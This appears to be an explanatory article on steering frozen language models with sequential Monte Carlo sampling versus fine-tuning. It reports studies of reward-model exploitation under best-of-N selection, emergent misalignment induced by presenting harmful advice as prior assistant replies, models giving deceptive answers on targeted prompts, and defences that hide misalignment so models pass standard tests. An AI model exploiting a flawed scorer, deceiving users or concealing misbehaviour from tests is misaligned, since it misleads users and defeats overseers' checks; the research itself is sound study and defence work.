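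KL-penalised fine-tuning has the same problem, because it has the same target distribution. It also stores the exploit in the weights, where it can affect prompts the developer never tested.

#### Hedging and pessimism

As a remedy, Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means choosing a selection strength near the peak of true quality. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of replies with both reward-model scores and true scores, which it uses to find the strength where the slope of true quality is zero. Because this calibration happens only once, the true scores could come from a stronger judge that would take too much computation to run on every reply.

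They tested this on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a reward model altered to misjudge the highest-scoring replies. Even when only the top 5% had wrong scores, a hedged method achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. True reward rose and then fell with some of these models, but fell from the start with others, in which case it was best to use the base model without selection.

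Hedging applies directly to SMC, with β as the setting to tune, but it doesn't correct the reward model. In the example, the best β is about 2.1, and even a perfect sampler with that value returns a good reply only 63% of the time.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the reward itself. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. On an unusual reply the prediction is poor, so they take the size of its error as a sign that the reward model may be unreliable there. The new score is

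r(x) − λ · (prediction error on x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an example of pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that treats uncertain rewards as low.

On GSM8K, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked highly a long, wrong solution that was not in the required answer format, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom.

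An SMC sampler could use the penalised score in its potential, which would change the target and could remove some of its errors. But the penalty is based on the assumption that unusual replies are suspect, so it would also lower the scores of excellent ones. It would not correct the reward model's mistakes on ordinary-looking text.

### Change over time

A system can also drift after deployment, when conversations get longer, users ask new kinds of questions, or the developer replaces a component. Fixed weights give the same probabilities only for the same input.

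#### Longer conversations

Text earlier in a conversation can produce an effect like emergent misalignment without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports, followed by a question from a broad test set. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when they presented the advice as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they presented it as an assistant's replies to follow. The gap remained when they removed all questions close to the subject of the examples. Several other models showed no gap.

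In a steered conversation, each reply the sampler selects becomes part of the history. If the reward model scores bad advice too highly, that advice builds up in the history and could influence later answers. The effect would probably be smaller than in the main experiment. A plain log of the assistant's earlier replies led to misaligned answers 3.9% of the time, and the rate rose to 52.3% only when the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style. Fine-tuned models such as Gemini have this weakness too.

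#### New kinds of prompt

Users may also ask questions that the reward model never saw in training. Yu and colleagues tried the same reward model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Best-of-N peaked at 17.3% accuracy and fell to 1.7% with 512 samples. The penalty, which they had trained only on GSM8K, kept accuracy at 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1%.

The base model didn't change, so the collapse came entirely from selecting with a scorer that was being used outside its range. A fine-tuned model can also behave badly on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't use the reward model when it replies. With a sampler, the developer has to monitor the scorer for as long as the system is in use, and should probably reduce β or turn steering off for prompts that look unfamiliar.

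#### A replaced base model

A twist estimates how a particular base model would finish a text, so it goes out of date when developers replace that model, which they do often. In the a/b example, the old model nearly always ended badly after *a*, so its optimal twists are 0.01 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*. Suppose a new model still starts with *a* 90% of the time but ends well after *a* with probability 0.9. In the new model's target, 91% of texts start with *a*. A sampler with the old twists still draws *a* only 10% of the time, and in about a third of runs with ten particles, no particle starts with *a*.

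The importance weights correct this error only with enough particles, and the effective sample size would not reveal the error. A twist network that takes the old model's internal activations as input may not work with the new model at all. Rollouts adapt automatically, since the new model generates the trial continuations. Exact checks, such as an SQL grammar, need no retraining because they depend only on the text. Fine-tuning requires similar maintenance, as the developer has to repeat it for every new base model.

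Freezing a model also requires control over its weights. A commercial provider can change a model without changing its name, so Liu and colleagues recorded the date of every test on a closed model. A developer who needs the same base model next year has to keep a copy of the weights.

### What a frozen model keeps

A frozen model keeps its faults as well as its abilities, so it can be far from harmless. Domingues and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with prompts that targeted deception. Before any further fine-tuning, the models gave deceptive answers at rates between 46% and 70%, though these rates don't describe ordinary use.

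*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the broad misalignment caused by narrow training depends on a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that exist before the training. Removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model the researchers had not fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Freezing the weights prevents training from strengthening this tendency toward misalignment, but an unusual context or a badly chosen potential could still trigger it.

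Steering a frozen model is also harder when the base model rarely behaves well. If only one reply in 10,000 meets the requirement, a sampler without a good twist will rarely find one. Even a perfect sampler could make an unrelated fault up to 10,000 times as frequent, by the p0(E)/Z bound. Fine-tuning, for instance on demonstrations, can raise the rate of good behaviour before deployment. If the base model almost never meets a requirement, some drift elsewhere may be acceptable in exchange for a usable model.

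### Limiting drift during fine-tuning

Developers can also reduce drift while changing the weights. Riemer and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised training and mixed in ordinary web text similar to the model's original training data, a technique called replay. Together, the two methods nearly eliminated the loss of general knowledge in Qwen models without hindering the new task. Adding one replayed text for every training example doubles the computation. The penalty requires the original model's probabilities, which are easy to get with LoRA by running the model with the adapter switched off.

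Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences against emergent misalignment.

| Defence | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Penalises distance from the original model | Hinders tasks that require very different behaviour, such as a synthetic arithmetic task |
| Persona vector | Adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so the weights have less reason to learn it | Can prevent learning altogether in reinforcement learning |
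| Inoculation prompt | Tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant | Protects a 7-billion-parameter model less well than a 32-billion one |
| Random good examples | Mixes general good replies into the training data | Gives moderate protection and makes replies less coherent |
| Selected good examples | Mixes in good replies that misaligned models find especially improbable | Requires deliberately misaligned models to select the examples |

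Using selected good examples worked best overall. The KL penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it penalizes wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. SMC has more freedom because it can move far from the base model on one prompt without affecting the others.

Domingues and colleagues note that existing defences reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, and that some only hide it. A model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data, so a developer has to repeat the tests with varied prompts after every round of training.

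A steered model needs new tests whenever the reward model, twist, β, number of particles or base model changes. If a test fails, the developer can run the same prompts with the sampler switched off to see whether the base model already had the fault. But each test takes more computation than it would with a fine-tuned model, because every prompt needs a full pool of particles.
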